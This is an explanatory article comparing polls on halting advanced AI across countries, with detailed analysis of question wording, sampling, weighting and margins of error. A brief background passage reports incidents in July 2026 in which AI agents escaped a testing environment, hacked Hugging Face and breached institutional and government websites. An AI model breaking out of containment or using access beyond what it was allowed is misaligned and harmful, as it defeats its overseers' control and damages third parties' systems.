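# Public support for halting advanced AI, compared across countries

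## What counts as support for a halt, and how polls measure it

Public support for halting advanced AI is the share of a country's people who want companies or governments to stop developing more powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, either temporarily or permanently. Pollsters have measured it since spring 2023, at first mainly in the United States and more recently in Britain, Canada and Western Europe, and have found large shares in favour. People in China and India, by contrast, are often more positive and optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the survey literature for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

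These findings come from different questions. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, an online database of 1,785 poll questions from 50 countries, includes questions about general feelings towards AI from 37 countries, but questions about a six-month pause from only two and about banning superintelligence (a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks) from only one. A person can feel optimistic about AI and still want to halt its most advanced forms, so an optimism score doesn't show whether a country's public supports a halt. Comparing support between countries requires knowing what each pollster asked, whom, and when.

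Whether such a difference affects law depends partly on salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, regardless of which side they take. Pollsters measure salience with separate questions. For example, the British firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years, and just over a third included AI development (GZERO Media, 2026). A country where a large majority supports a pause could still have no law requiring one if few voters would change their vote over it.

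### The events behind the questions

Much of the language of later polls came from two public appeals organised by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from new technology. In March 2023 the institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request did not cover other AI research or products already on the market. By 14 April Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was polling Americans on a pause. In the second appeal, on 22 October 2025, a group including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry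 called for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The prohibition would be lifted only after broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in.

The polls of autumn 2026 followed a run of incidents. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, adds that agents from major companies also breached the websites of research institutions and government agencies, and that in September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. That month, people inside the industry issued a series of warnings.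 Even leaders of the companies building the most capable models wanted a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), while President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage. Pollsters began surveying the public at once, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presents its findings as a response to that week's warnings.

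### Pause, ban, slowdown and regulation

A halt is any pause or ban on developing more advanced AI. Slowdowns and regulations that allow development to continue do not count.

| Position | What its supporters want | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A temporary stop to developing more powerful AI systems, for a set time or until developers satisfy a condition | Should companies stop training more powerful AI systems for six months? |
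| Conditional ban | A legal prohibition that lifts once developers pass a stated test | Should the law forbid superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe? |
| Permanent ban | A legal prohibition with no end date | Should the law forbid superintelligence for good? |
| Slowdown | Continued development at a lower pace | Should companies develop AI more slowly than they do now? |
| Regulation | Rules for how companies develop, test or sell AI | Should new AI systems have to pass a safety test before release? |

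An open-ended pause is close to a conditional ban. The main difference is that companies can pause by agreement, whereas a ban needs a law. Supporters of the 2025 statement, which asks for a conditional ban, have described it in incompatible ways. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, used "moratorium" in its headline.

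Poll summaries also blur the difference between a conditional halt and a permanent ban. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, covers a US survey for the institute in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, including 30% who wanted it never developed. The press release describes the whole 64% as people who would wait for scientific agreement on safety. Questions about regulation are even less specific. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI, and a person who answers no could want anything from labelling rules to a permanent ban.

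A person can consistently hold several of these positions. Someone who wants a six-month pause now may want strict regulation afterwards, and may settle for a slowdown if governments refuse to go further. A permanent ban on superintelligence is compatible with slowing the development of all other AI systems. Two positions conflict only when they would apply different rules to the same systems at the same time.

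The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a Bryson Gillette survey in which 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. These shares add up to 137%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 37% supported both. General support for AI is also compatible with support for a halt. *Support for AI Development* (2024) found that average American support for developing AI was above the midpoint of the scale in 82 weeks of surveys, while *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that majorities in 2023 supported slowing AI down and banning AI smarter than humans.

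### Forced-choice and support-oppose questions

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one of two or more stated positions. Public First used one in September 2026 for the news organisation POLITICO, in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Respondents could say either that AI is already good enough and developers should therefore pause to reduce the risks, or that work on more powerful systems should continue because of its benefits, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Neither statement fits a person who wants a slowdown. That person may well choose the pause as the nearer of the two, which would help reconcile the POLITICO result with CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which found that same week that Americans want to slow AI development but not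 stop it.

A support-oppose question describes one proposal and asks whether the respondent is for or against it. Its weakness is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement or proposal whatever its content. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a battery of separate items instead of a single forced choice to capture mixed preferences. It measured support for a slowdown with three statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One of the three read "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", and the researchers reversed the scores on that item before averaging. A respondent who strongly agrees with everything therefore scores 7, 7 and 1, an average of 5. All three statements on bans favoured a ban, so the same respondent averages 7 there. Acquiescence could therefore explain part of any measured support for a ban.

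Researchers can test how much the format matters with a split-sample experiment, which gives random groups different wordings, so that any difference in answers beyond chance is due to the wording. Two problems can still distort comparisons between countries, even if every country gets the same wording. The first is response style, a habit of using an answer scale in a certain way, such as avoiding its ends. Where people avoid the ends, fewer will "strongly support" a pause even if their views match those of people elsewhere. The second is preference falsification, which means giving an answer that differs from one's private view because the true answer feels unsafe or unwelcome.

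Questions about the pace of AI development should be treated separately from questions about a halt. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found in September 2026 that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, but that answer doesn't show what they want done about it. Pointer nevertheless reported the answers of people under 30 as a belief that the technology "should be slowed".

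### Samples, weights and the margin of error

In a random sample, also called a probability sample, the pollster selects people from the whole population by chance, and everyone has a known probability of selection. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a panel drawn this way. An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers who answer online surveys. YouGov selects respondents from such a panel to resemble the population. A pollster's description does not always show which kind of sample it used. Bryson Gillette reached people through text messages and an online panel and describes all of them as randomly selected, but selecting people at random from a pool of volunteers does not produce a random sample of the population.

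Weighting corrects known imbalances between a sample and the population. If women make up half of the population but 40% of the sample, the pollster multiplies each woman's answer by 1.25 (0.5 / 0.4) and each man's by about 0.83 (0.5 / 0.6). If 60% of the women and 40% of the men favour a pause, the result moves from 48% to 50%. Pollsters usually weight on several traits at once. CBS News/YouGov (2026) used gender, age, race and education, among others. Weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured, so if people who join online panels are more at ease with technology than others of their age and education, the bias stays in the result.

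The margin of error describes how far chance alone is likely to move the result of a random sample. At the customary 95% level of confidence,

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of respondents who give an answer, written as a fraction, and n is their number. The margin is largest when p is 0.5, the value that pollsters normally use. For 2,000 people, 0.25 / 2,000 is 0.000125, the square root of that is about 0.0112, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.022, or about 2.2 percentage points. For 1,000 people the margin is 3.1 points. Support for a pause in the POLITICO poll peaked at 50.8%, in Britain, which with a margin of 2.2 points is not enough to establish a majority.

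Published margins are often wider than the formula gives, usually because unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. CBS News reported a margin of 2.7 points for 2,064 adults in May 2026, where the formula gives 2.2. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the American advocacy group AIPI, reports 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters, where the formula gives 3.1. The published margins are what simple random samples of roughly 1,300 and 540 people would produce. The margin for a difference between two countries is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For two samples of 2,000, that is √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points. For opt-in panels, even this figure assumes that weighting has made the volunteers equivalent to a random sample, and no margin of error covers mistakes in wording or translation.

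Offering a "don't know" option can change poll results by more than sampling error does. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 14% of respondents chose "Not sure" on a question about AI and jobs, while only 1% gave no answer to another AI question that lacked that option. In Britain, King's College London found that around a quarter to a third of respondents answered "don't know" to a set of attitude statements.

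Differences in how many respondents are counted as unsure can look like a change of opinion. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports that in 2023 48.9% of its American respondents called the pace of AI too fast and 18.6% were not sure. The 64% in the September 2026 poll looks like a rise of 15 points, but the three answers in that poll's published result account for 99% of respondents, which leaves almost no room for unsure ones. Excluding the unsure respondents from the 2023 survey raises its share to 60% (48.9 / 81.4) and reduces the rise to about 4 points. This assumes that they would have divided as everyone else did, which may be wrong.

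### Checks on a cross-country claim

Sponsors affect polls mainly through what they choose to ask and how they present the answers. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Before answering its survey, respondents read that critics warn of extreme risks and proponents promise enormous benefits. Afterwards, 5% wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded in the press release that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% includes undecided respondents and the roughly one in ten who would leave development to normal business processes. Google, which develops AI, commissioned Ipsos (2026), an online survey of about 21,000 adults in 21 countries. Neither sponsorship makes the figures false, but both are reasons to check the questionnaire before relying on the headline figures.

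A claim that one country's public wants a halt more than another's has to pass these checks:

- Did people in both countries answer the same question, with the same definitions and answer options, in an accurate translation?
- Did the interviews take place at the same time, and in particular on the same side of the incidents and warnings of July to September 2026?
- Are the samples comparable in how the pollsters recruited and weighted them, and in which parts of the population they could reach?
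- Did both pollsters offer "don't know", and did both keep those answers in the percentages?
- Who paid for each poll, and did they publish the full questionnaire and results?

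## How question wording changes the American result

Americans have answered more poll questions about a halt than any other public, so the United States is the best place to see the effect of wording separately from differences between countries. In a single June 2026 survey, support for some form of halt ranged from 21% to 82%, depending on how the pollster asked the question.

### Pause questions in 2023

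YouGov asked Americans about a pause soon after the open letter of March 2023, and between 58% and 61% supported one, depending on the version of the question. Respondents read that technology leaders had called for the pause because they feared for society. In April, Rethink Priorities changed the framing to also mention experts who opposed a pause, and support was 51%. Mentioning only the call for a pause gives people a reason to support it but no reason to oppose it, which matters most for people who have never thought about the subject.

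The two organisations interviewed different people in different weeks rather than running a split-sample experiment, so the drop of 7 to 10 points isn't purely an effect of wording.

A question about speed produced a larger majority that year. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that YouGov interviewed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), and 72% wanted to slow down AI development while 8% wanted to speed it up. That 72% is 21 points more than Rethink Priorities found for a pause, which would make sense if many people want slower development but not a stop.

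### What the 64% against superhuman AI consists of

The Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 adults, which Bryson Gillette carried out between 29 September and 5 October 2025, gave respondents several positions on how superhuman AI should be developed. They included:

- never developing it
- developing it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe
- developing it through normal business processes
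- developing it as quickly as possible

The 64% that Bryson Gillette counts as "not bought in" combines people who chose "never" with people who chose "only after confirming". Since 30% chose "never", about 34% chose to wait for proof of safety. Another 16% were "bought in", meaning they accepted normal business processes or wanted maximum speed. The firm classes another 16% as "ambiguous", and the remaining 4% fall into no group. So a majority opposes building superhuman AI now, but neither never building it nor waiting for proof of safety has majority support on its own.

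In the same figures, the 95% of Americans who supposedly don't want a race to superintelligence include four groups: the 64% who were not bought in, the 16% who were ambiguous, the 4% who fall into no group, and about 11% who accepted normal business processes (the 16% who accept building superhuman AI, minus the 5% who wanted maximum speed). Counting the 11% as opponents of a race is especially doubtful, because the Future of Life Institute itself describes the leading companies as openly racing. If racing is how these companies normally do business, people who would leave development to normal business processes are accepting the race. The data support the claim that 64% oppose building superhuman AI under current conditions and 16% accept it.

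Bryson Gillette also asked about "expert-level" AI, which it defined as systems that work independently and perform as well as skilled human professionals across a wide range of tasks. 17% chose "never" and 40% chose to halt until it is proven safe, a total of 57%. For superhuman AI, the total was 7 points higher, but the share choosing "never" was 13 points higher. If a poll doesn't define "advanced AI", respondents can imagine either kind.

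The two questions also described the risks differently. Respondents read that critics warn of "significant" risks from expert-level AI but "extreme" ones from superhuman AI. The second question also included a statement that many researchers think the step from one to the other could take only months or weeks. Some of the 13 points may come from these differences rather than the definition.

The survey also contains a sign of acquiescence. Bryson Gillette tested what respondents knew about current AI and grouped the lowest-scoring 15% together. When this group rated approaches to AI separately, 39% supported unrestricted development, yet an immediate pause was among the three approaches they supported most. When asked to choose a single position, only 21% favored expert-level AI and 23% favored superhuman AI. People who know little about a subject may agree to incompatible proposals when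 they rate each one separately. The institute's other halt figure, 64% for an immediate pause until safety is proven, comes from the same list of separately rated approaches.

### The same ban against two alternatives

AIPI's survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 included a direct test of how much the alternative matters. Respondents chose between two approaches to regulation at a time, and the pairs came from three options:

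- **No regulation.** Users of AI carry all responsibility for illegal activity, and the companies that make it face no additional rules.
- **Guardrails.** Companies must build safety measures into their most advanced models, including measures that prevent AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control.
- **Ban.** Building systems more powerful than today's is illegal for the time being, until research proves that such systems would be safe.

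The last of these is a conditional ban, although the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) calls it a ban. In AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, and guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for an almost identically worded ban was therefore 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was guardrails.

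The answers are consistent, because a voter who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban in one pair and reject it in another. AIPI says it used split samples for several topics but gives no separate sample sizes for these pairs. If the same people answered all three questions, at least 42% of voters (63 minus 21) chose the ban only when guardrails were not available. A campaigner can truthfully report that 63% of voters would ban more powerful AI, but for most of those voters a ban is a second choice.

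AIPI concludes that support for a ban is mainly a refusal to leave AI unregulated. The results fit that reading, but the wording helped guardrails win. The questions described guardrails partly by the results they would achieve, such as preventing AI from evading human control. Much of the argument over a halt is about whether any safety measure can do that, and voters who doubt it had no way to say so. The report also says that the central questions presented regulation alongside the argument against it, but the published wording of these three pairs contains no argument against any option.

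The 82% comes from another question in the same survey and is the share who agreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control them; 8% disagreed. Such a rule would be a conditional ban. The question differs from the pairs in ways that probably all raise agreement: it mentions no law or ban, concerns only systems smarter than humans, offers no alternative, and uses an agree-disagree format, which encourages people to agree whatever the statement says. In AIPI's survey, the same people may have preferred guardrails to a ban and also supported waiting until control is proven, which would mean rejecting a halt in one answer and favouring it in another.

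Arguments against a proposal appear to reduce support for it. Between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with AIPI's three agree-disagree statements, which came without counterarguments. Support was lower, at 59% to 71%, for three proposals for government testing or review of AI, at least two of which came with arguments from supporters and critics. The subjects differ, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the three pairs, but it suggests that acquiescence is strongest when respondents hear only one side.

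Support for banning local data centres, the buildings that house the computers on which AI runs, also depended on the alternative offered. 57% preferred to have none built when the alternative was data centres without special rules for AI, compared with 38% when it was data centres with guardrails and job protections such as retraining. AIPI worded the ban identically in both questions, so the 19-point drop comes from the change in the alternative.

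### Questions that mention China

A common argument against a halt is that China would continue while the United States stopped. Two American polls named China in the question and got very different results. In December 2025, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks to the country, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In March 2026, the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or having strict regulation that might allow countries like China to lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, and strict regulation for 33%.

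Excluding respondents who chose neither, the Napolitan poll splits 57% to 43% (43 / 76 and 33 / 76), still far from 80% to 20%. The difference probably comes from how each question described the alternative to competing with China. In the Fox News question, the alternative was a "careful approach", which few people would reject. In the Napolitan question, it was strict regulation, with the risk of losing American leadership. A question therefore tests the competition argument fairly when it presents falling behind China as a consequence of caution, because respondents can choose caution without accepting any loss if China appears only as a reason for speed.

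The 2025 Axios Harris poll, which did not mention China, supports this reading. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% said companies should get AI right even if that means slower progress, while 23% preferred rapid progress despite errors. These figures are close to the Fox News result. Mentioning China seems to have changed little when the other option was so easy to accept.

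In the AIPI survey, respondents were told that opponents of international safety standards feared adversaries like China would carry on without restrictions. Support for the standards was 55%, with 26% opposed. A formal safety review had 65% support when the critics' objections were only red tape, slower innovation and government control. Republicans supported the standards by 49% to 33% and the review by 66% to 18%. The proposals themselves differ, so these figures can't show how much mentioning China changed support. None of these polls asked about a halt both with and without a warning that China could get ahead, which would be needed to measure that effect.

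### Unsure respondents and the pace of AI

Several pollsters have asked whether AI is developing too fast. Their questions differ mainly in whether respondents could say they were unsure.

| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, unsure excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, January | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
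| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | none published | 65% |

The January figures come from Blue Rose Research (2026), which surveyed 8,559 people through online panels. The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The last column shows "too fast" as a share of the three definite answers. By that measure, concern would have fallen 10 points between February and September, despite the summer's incidents.

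A more likely explanation is that unsure people divide differently from everyone else. Between the Pew and AP-NORC polls, "too fast" rose by 1 point, "about right" by 8 and "too slow" by 6, a total close to the 16% who were unsure in February. Without an "unsure" option, most of them may have chosen something other than "too fast". The comparison can't prove this, because the question wording and samples differ and opinion may have moved. But it is still a reason not to exclude unsure respondents routinely, since removing "don't know" could reduce the majority among people with an opinion.

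Another September poll found that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor in *The public wants a say in AI development*. The gap between that figure and 64% could come from polling voters rather than adults, from the answer options or from the sample, but the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Four results from September 2026

Within a few weeks, four polls seemed to give four answers about whether Americans want to halt AI.

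| Poll | Respondents | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| POLITICO/Public First | More than 2,000 adults | Pause, or continue work on more powerful AI | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% unsure |
| CBS News/YouGov | About 2,050 adults | What should happen to AI development | Most want it slowed, few want it stopped |
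| AP-NORC | Adults | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast |

The Data for Progress and POLITICO polls both asked about a pause, but support differs by 20 points. Part of the gap comes from unsure respondents. Data for Progress left only 7% without a definite answer, against 22% in the POLITICO poll. Counting only people who took a side gives:

Data for Progress: 68 / (68 + 25) = 68 / 93 = 73%

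POLITICO: 48 / (48 + 31) = 48 / 79 = 61%

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, so on this calculation "don't know" explains about 8 points. That assumes unsure people would have split like the rest, which the questions about pace give reason to doubt. If the POLITICO poll had also left only 7% unsure, 15 more people in every 100 would have had to choose. Even if all 15 had chosen the pause, support would have been 63%, still 5 points below 68%. Chance alone can't explain the remaining 12 points, because the margin of error for a difference between random samples of these sizes is between 3 and 4 points.

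Some of the remaining difference may come from polling likely voters rather than all adults. In the AIPI survey, 84% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI, compared with 76% of people who had not voted or had voted for someone else. If support for a pause follows the same pattern, and a third of adults are non-voters, a sample of all adults would show about 4 points less support than a sample of voters (a third of the roughly 11-point gap). This is only an illustration, because an off switch isn't a pause and the survey's group of non-voters was small.

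The description of the bill could account for much of the remaining difference. Common Dreams, a progressive news site that reported the Data for Progress results, explains what the bill would do but doesn't reproduce the question or say whether respondents heard any argument against the bill. If they heard only what it does and why, their prompt was one-sided, like the one in 2023, and acquiescence would add to the effect. The POLITICO question, by contrast, included a reason to continue, the benefits of more powerful AI.

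Both questions also combine things that some people would want to separate. Data for Progress asked about a temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence together. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the pause would last until a federal regulator has established safety rules. A respondent who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. The POLITICO poll paired the pause with the statement that AI is already good enough, which someone who wants better AI but fears the risks may not believe. Such combinations can lower support in either poll, but measuring the effect would require asking about each part separately.

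Timing probably didn't cause the higher support in the Data for Progress poll. The firm published its results on 9 September, one day after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about superhuman systems. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that Public First interviewed people online from 13 to 15 September. By then, Anthropic's chief executive had also called for a slower race, and the additional warnings should have raised support for a pause in the later poll. However, President Trump called the risk of extinction from AI a "hoax" on 14 September, which may have discouraged some of his supporters from choosing a pause.

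The CBS News and AP-NORC results are consistent with the others once one allows for the missing middle option. Suppose that among 100 Americans, 10 want AI development stopped, 54 want it slower, 27 like the present pace, 8 want it faster and 1 has no view. (The 10 is a guess at "few"; the other numbers follow from AP-NORC's shares.) Their answers can vary with the question even if their views stay the same. Asked about the pace, 64 say "too fast". Asked to choose between slowing and stopping, 54 of them choose slowing and 10 choose stopping. If the only options are to pause or continue, 48 choose a pause: the 10 who want development stopped and 38 of those who want it slower. If they are asked about a bill that sounds reasonable, 68 support it: all 64 who say "too fast" and 4 others.

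The example shows that the four results don't contradict one another, though it doesn't prove that American opinion is actually divided this way. The 48 cited as support for a halt may include many people who would settle for less. The AIPI survey also suggests this, since support for a ban fell sharply once respondents had another way to reject unregulated AI.

### What sponsors choose to ask

The Future of Life Institute wants superintelligence prohibited, and its survey led to a headline about how many people oppose superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) publishes its polls as evidence for mandatory safety rules, as in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, and its survey found that voters prefer such rules to a ban. Each organisation found the public close to its own position, but both findings can be accurate because the Future of Life Institute asked about regulation and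 a pause as separate proposals, while AIPI made people choose between them.

One way to check for sponsor effects is to compare the advocacy groups' polls with polls by organizations that aren't campaigning. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found in February and March 2026 that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Quinnipiac University found in March that 74% thought it was not doing enough. In the advocacy groups' polls, 73% favored slow, heavily regulated development and 78% preferred guardrails to none. The questions differ, but the advocates' results are not far above the universities'. AIPI also reports that it had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers. This supports AIPI's choice of sample, but it doesn't test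 the choice of questions because YouGov used the same wording.

This suggests that a sponsor's main influence is in choosing which comparison to publicize. The battleground release reports that in states with competitive Senate races, 81% preferred guardrails and 6% preferred no regulation. Some of the 81% might have chosen a conditional ban if it had been a third option. In the national survey, 21% preferred the ban to guardrails, so the 81% did not necessarily reject a halt.

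Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, tested a bill by two progressive lawmakers before they introduced it. A high figure helps the lawmakers show that the bill is popular. In its announcement, Sanders's office describes the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control, and a pollster who used such language would get more support than one who described the same provisions neutrally.

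POLITICO, CBS News and the Associated Press have no declared position on a halt, but they need something to report, and the answer options in their polls led to different stories. CBS News could report that Americans want AI slowed but not stopped because its poll let respondents distinguish between the two. Fox News had a Democratic and a Republican firm direct its poll jointly, which protects against wording that favors one party but not against an answer option that almost everyone likes.

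### Party and age differences

The distance between Democrats and Republicans also depends on the question.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch (AIPI) | 88% | 83% | 5 points |
| A ban rather than guardrails (AIPI) | 26% | 18% | 8 points |
| The bill with a pause and a superintelligence ban (Data for Progress) | 72% | 63% | 9 points |
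| A ban rather than no regulation (AIPI) | 73% | 56% | 17 points |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 points |

AIPI describes party differences as negligible and says the widest in its study is 11 points, on export controls, but its published results show a 17-point difference on the ban. The low figures in the table come partly from questions that are easy to agree with. Almost nobody loses anything by endorsing an off switch, so members of both parties endorse it. When the alternative is having no regulation, Republicans who dislike business regulation can choose that, and 24% of Republicans did, compared with 11% of Democrats.

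Republican support for a pause looks much less certain in the POLITICO poll than in the Data for Progress poll. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% preferred a pause and 40% preferred to continue, according to Irtafax. Among only those who chose one of these options, 52% preferred a pause (44 / 84), which is nearly a tie. Almost half of Trump's voters also said that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead means taking risks. Republican voters and Trump voters are not quite the same group, but they overlap enough that the 63% support for the bill in the Data for Progress poll does not seem firm. Some of that support might disappear if the bill's opponents campaigned on competition with China.

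Polls differ on whether younger or older Americans are more worried about AI. In the AIPI survey, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. The AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among people 60 or older. AIPI asked people to weigh concern about risks against excitement, while AP-NORC asked about the pace of development, and young people could be both more excited about AI and more worried about its speed. The samples may also matter, since young people who join opt-in panels may be unusually comfortable with technology.

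### Repeated questions and the October poll

Asking the same question at different times avoids most of these problems, and the results show that American opinion of AI had worsened before the incidents of summer 2026. Quinnipiac University found that the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. In the Napolitan polls, in July 2025, 48% of registered voters called AI programs good for America and 28% called them bad; in March 2026 the two answers tied at 39%. They had also nearly tied in June 2023, at 35% to 34%, so the 2026 result was a return to an earlier balance.

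These questions measure general opinion and views of regulation. Measuring a trend in support for a halt would require repeating a pause or ban question word for word. The figures of 51% in 2023, 64% in 2025 and 68% in 2026 come from different pollsters who asked about different proposals, so wording could explain the entire apparent rise of 17 points.

In October 2026 an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 57% of Americans considered AI bad for society and 42% good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Asked about themselves, 50% said AI was good for them and 49% bad. A third saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans. In the September POLITICO poll, majorities in all six countries, including the United States, saw at least a moderate risk of extinction.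 The two polls may reflect much the same American opinion, because the POLITICO figure includes people who saw only a moderate risk and the ABC figure leaves them out.

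## Britain and Western Europe on the same questions

POLITICO's September 2026 poll is the most direct comparison of support for a halt across countries, because Public First asked the same question in all six countries between 13 and 15 September. It interviewed more than 2,000 adults online in each country. Differences between countries can still come from translation or from who joins online panels.

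### Pause or continue in six countries

Respondents who didn't want to choose between pausing and continuing could say they didn't know, as Xataka's *De forma sorprendente, España es bastante más pro-IA* points out.

| Country | Pause | Continue | Unsure | Pause, unsure excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 50.8% | 32.8% | 16% | 61% |
| United States | 48% | 30.6% | 22% | 61% |
| Canada | 45–51% | 33.0% | 16–22% | 58–61% |
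| France | 45–51% | 33.4% | 16–22% | 57–60% |
| Spain | 46.8% | 39.8% | 13% | 54% |
| Germany | 45.1% | 39.3% | 16% | 53% |

The shares for continuing come from Xataka, and the American figures for pausing and "unsure" come from Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). For the other countries, "unsure" is 100 minus the first two columns. Canada and France have ranges because their support for a pause lay between Germany's, the lowest, and Britain's, the highest. Their last column is still fairly precise because it depends heavily on the share who chose to continue.

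Translations of POLITICO's article differ on whether the poll found majorities. The Romanian version, in Digi24, reports that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a suspension. The Greek version, topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), reports a "relative majority", meaning the largest group, whether or not it exceeds half. The figures fit the Greek wording. The pause was the most popular answer in Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States, but of these four only Britain passed 50%, by less than a point.

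The lead of "pause" over "continue" is probably not due to sampling error, even in Germany, where it was smallest at 5.8 points. The margin of error for the German lead is about 4.0 points. This is wider than the margin for either answer's share alone, partly because a person who picks one answer can't pick the other.

Among people who took a side, about six in ten in Britain, the United States, Canada and France wanted a pause, compared with slightly more than half in Spain and Germany (last column). This difference is less clear in the first column because 22% of Americans took no side. American support for a pause was only about 3 points higher than German support, but American support for continuing was almost 9 points lower.

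People who voted for neither main candidate in 2024 account for much of the American uncertainty. According to Blaze Media, 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters didn't know, compared with 22% of all adults. If a third of the sample voted for neither, about 37% of them must have been unsure to bring the overall figure to 22%. Support for a pause was also 14 points higher among Harris voters (58%) than Trump voters (44%), a wider gap than between any two countries. Britain and Germany differed by 5.7 points.

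### Which gaps exceed sampling error

British support for a pause was 5.7 points higher than German support. With 2,000 people in each country, the margin of error for this difference is about 3.1 points, so the real gap could be anywhere from 2.6 to 8.8 points.

Britain's lead over the United States is much less certain. The published figures put it at 2.8 points (50.8 minus 48), which is within the margin of error. The American figure is rounded, and the other two American answers imply that it was slightly below 48%, so the lead may have been closer to 3.1 points, right at the margin. Either way, this poll can't establish that Britons want a pause more than Americans do.

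The gap between Britain and Germany, at 5.7 points, remains statistically significant under the stricter test needed because it is the largest of many. Six countries make 15 pairs, and at the 95% level about one comparison in 20 will exceed its margin by chance when no real difference exists. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error among all 15 pairs, which raises the threshold from 3.1 points to about 4.6.

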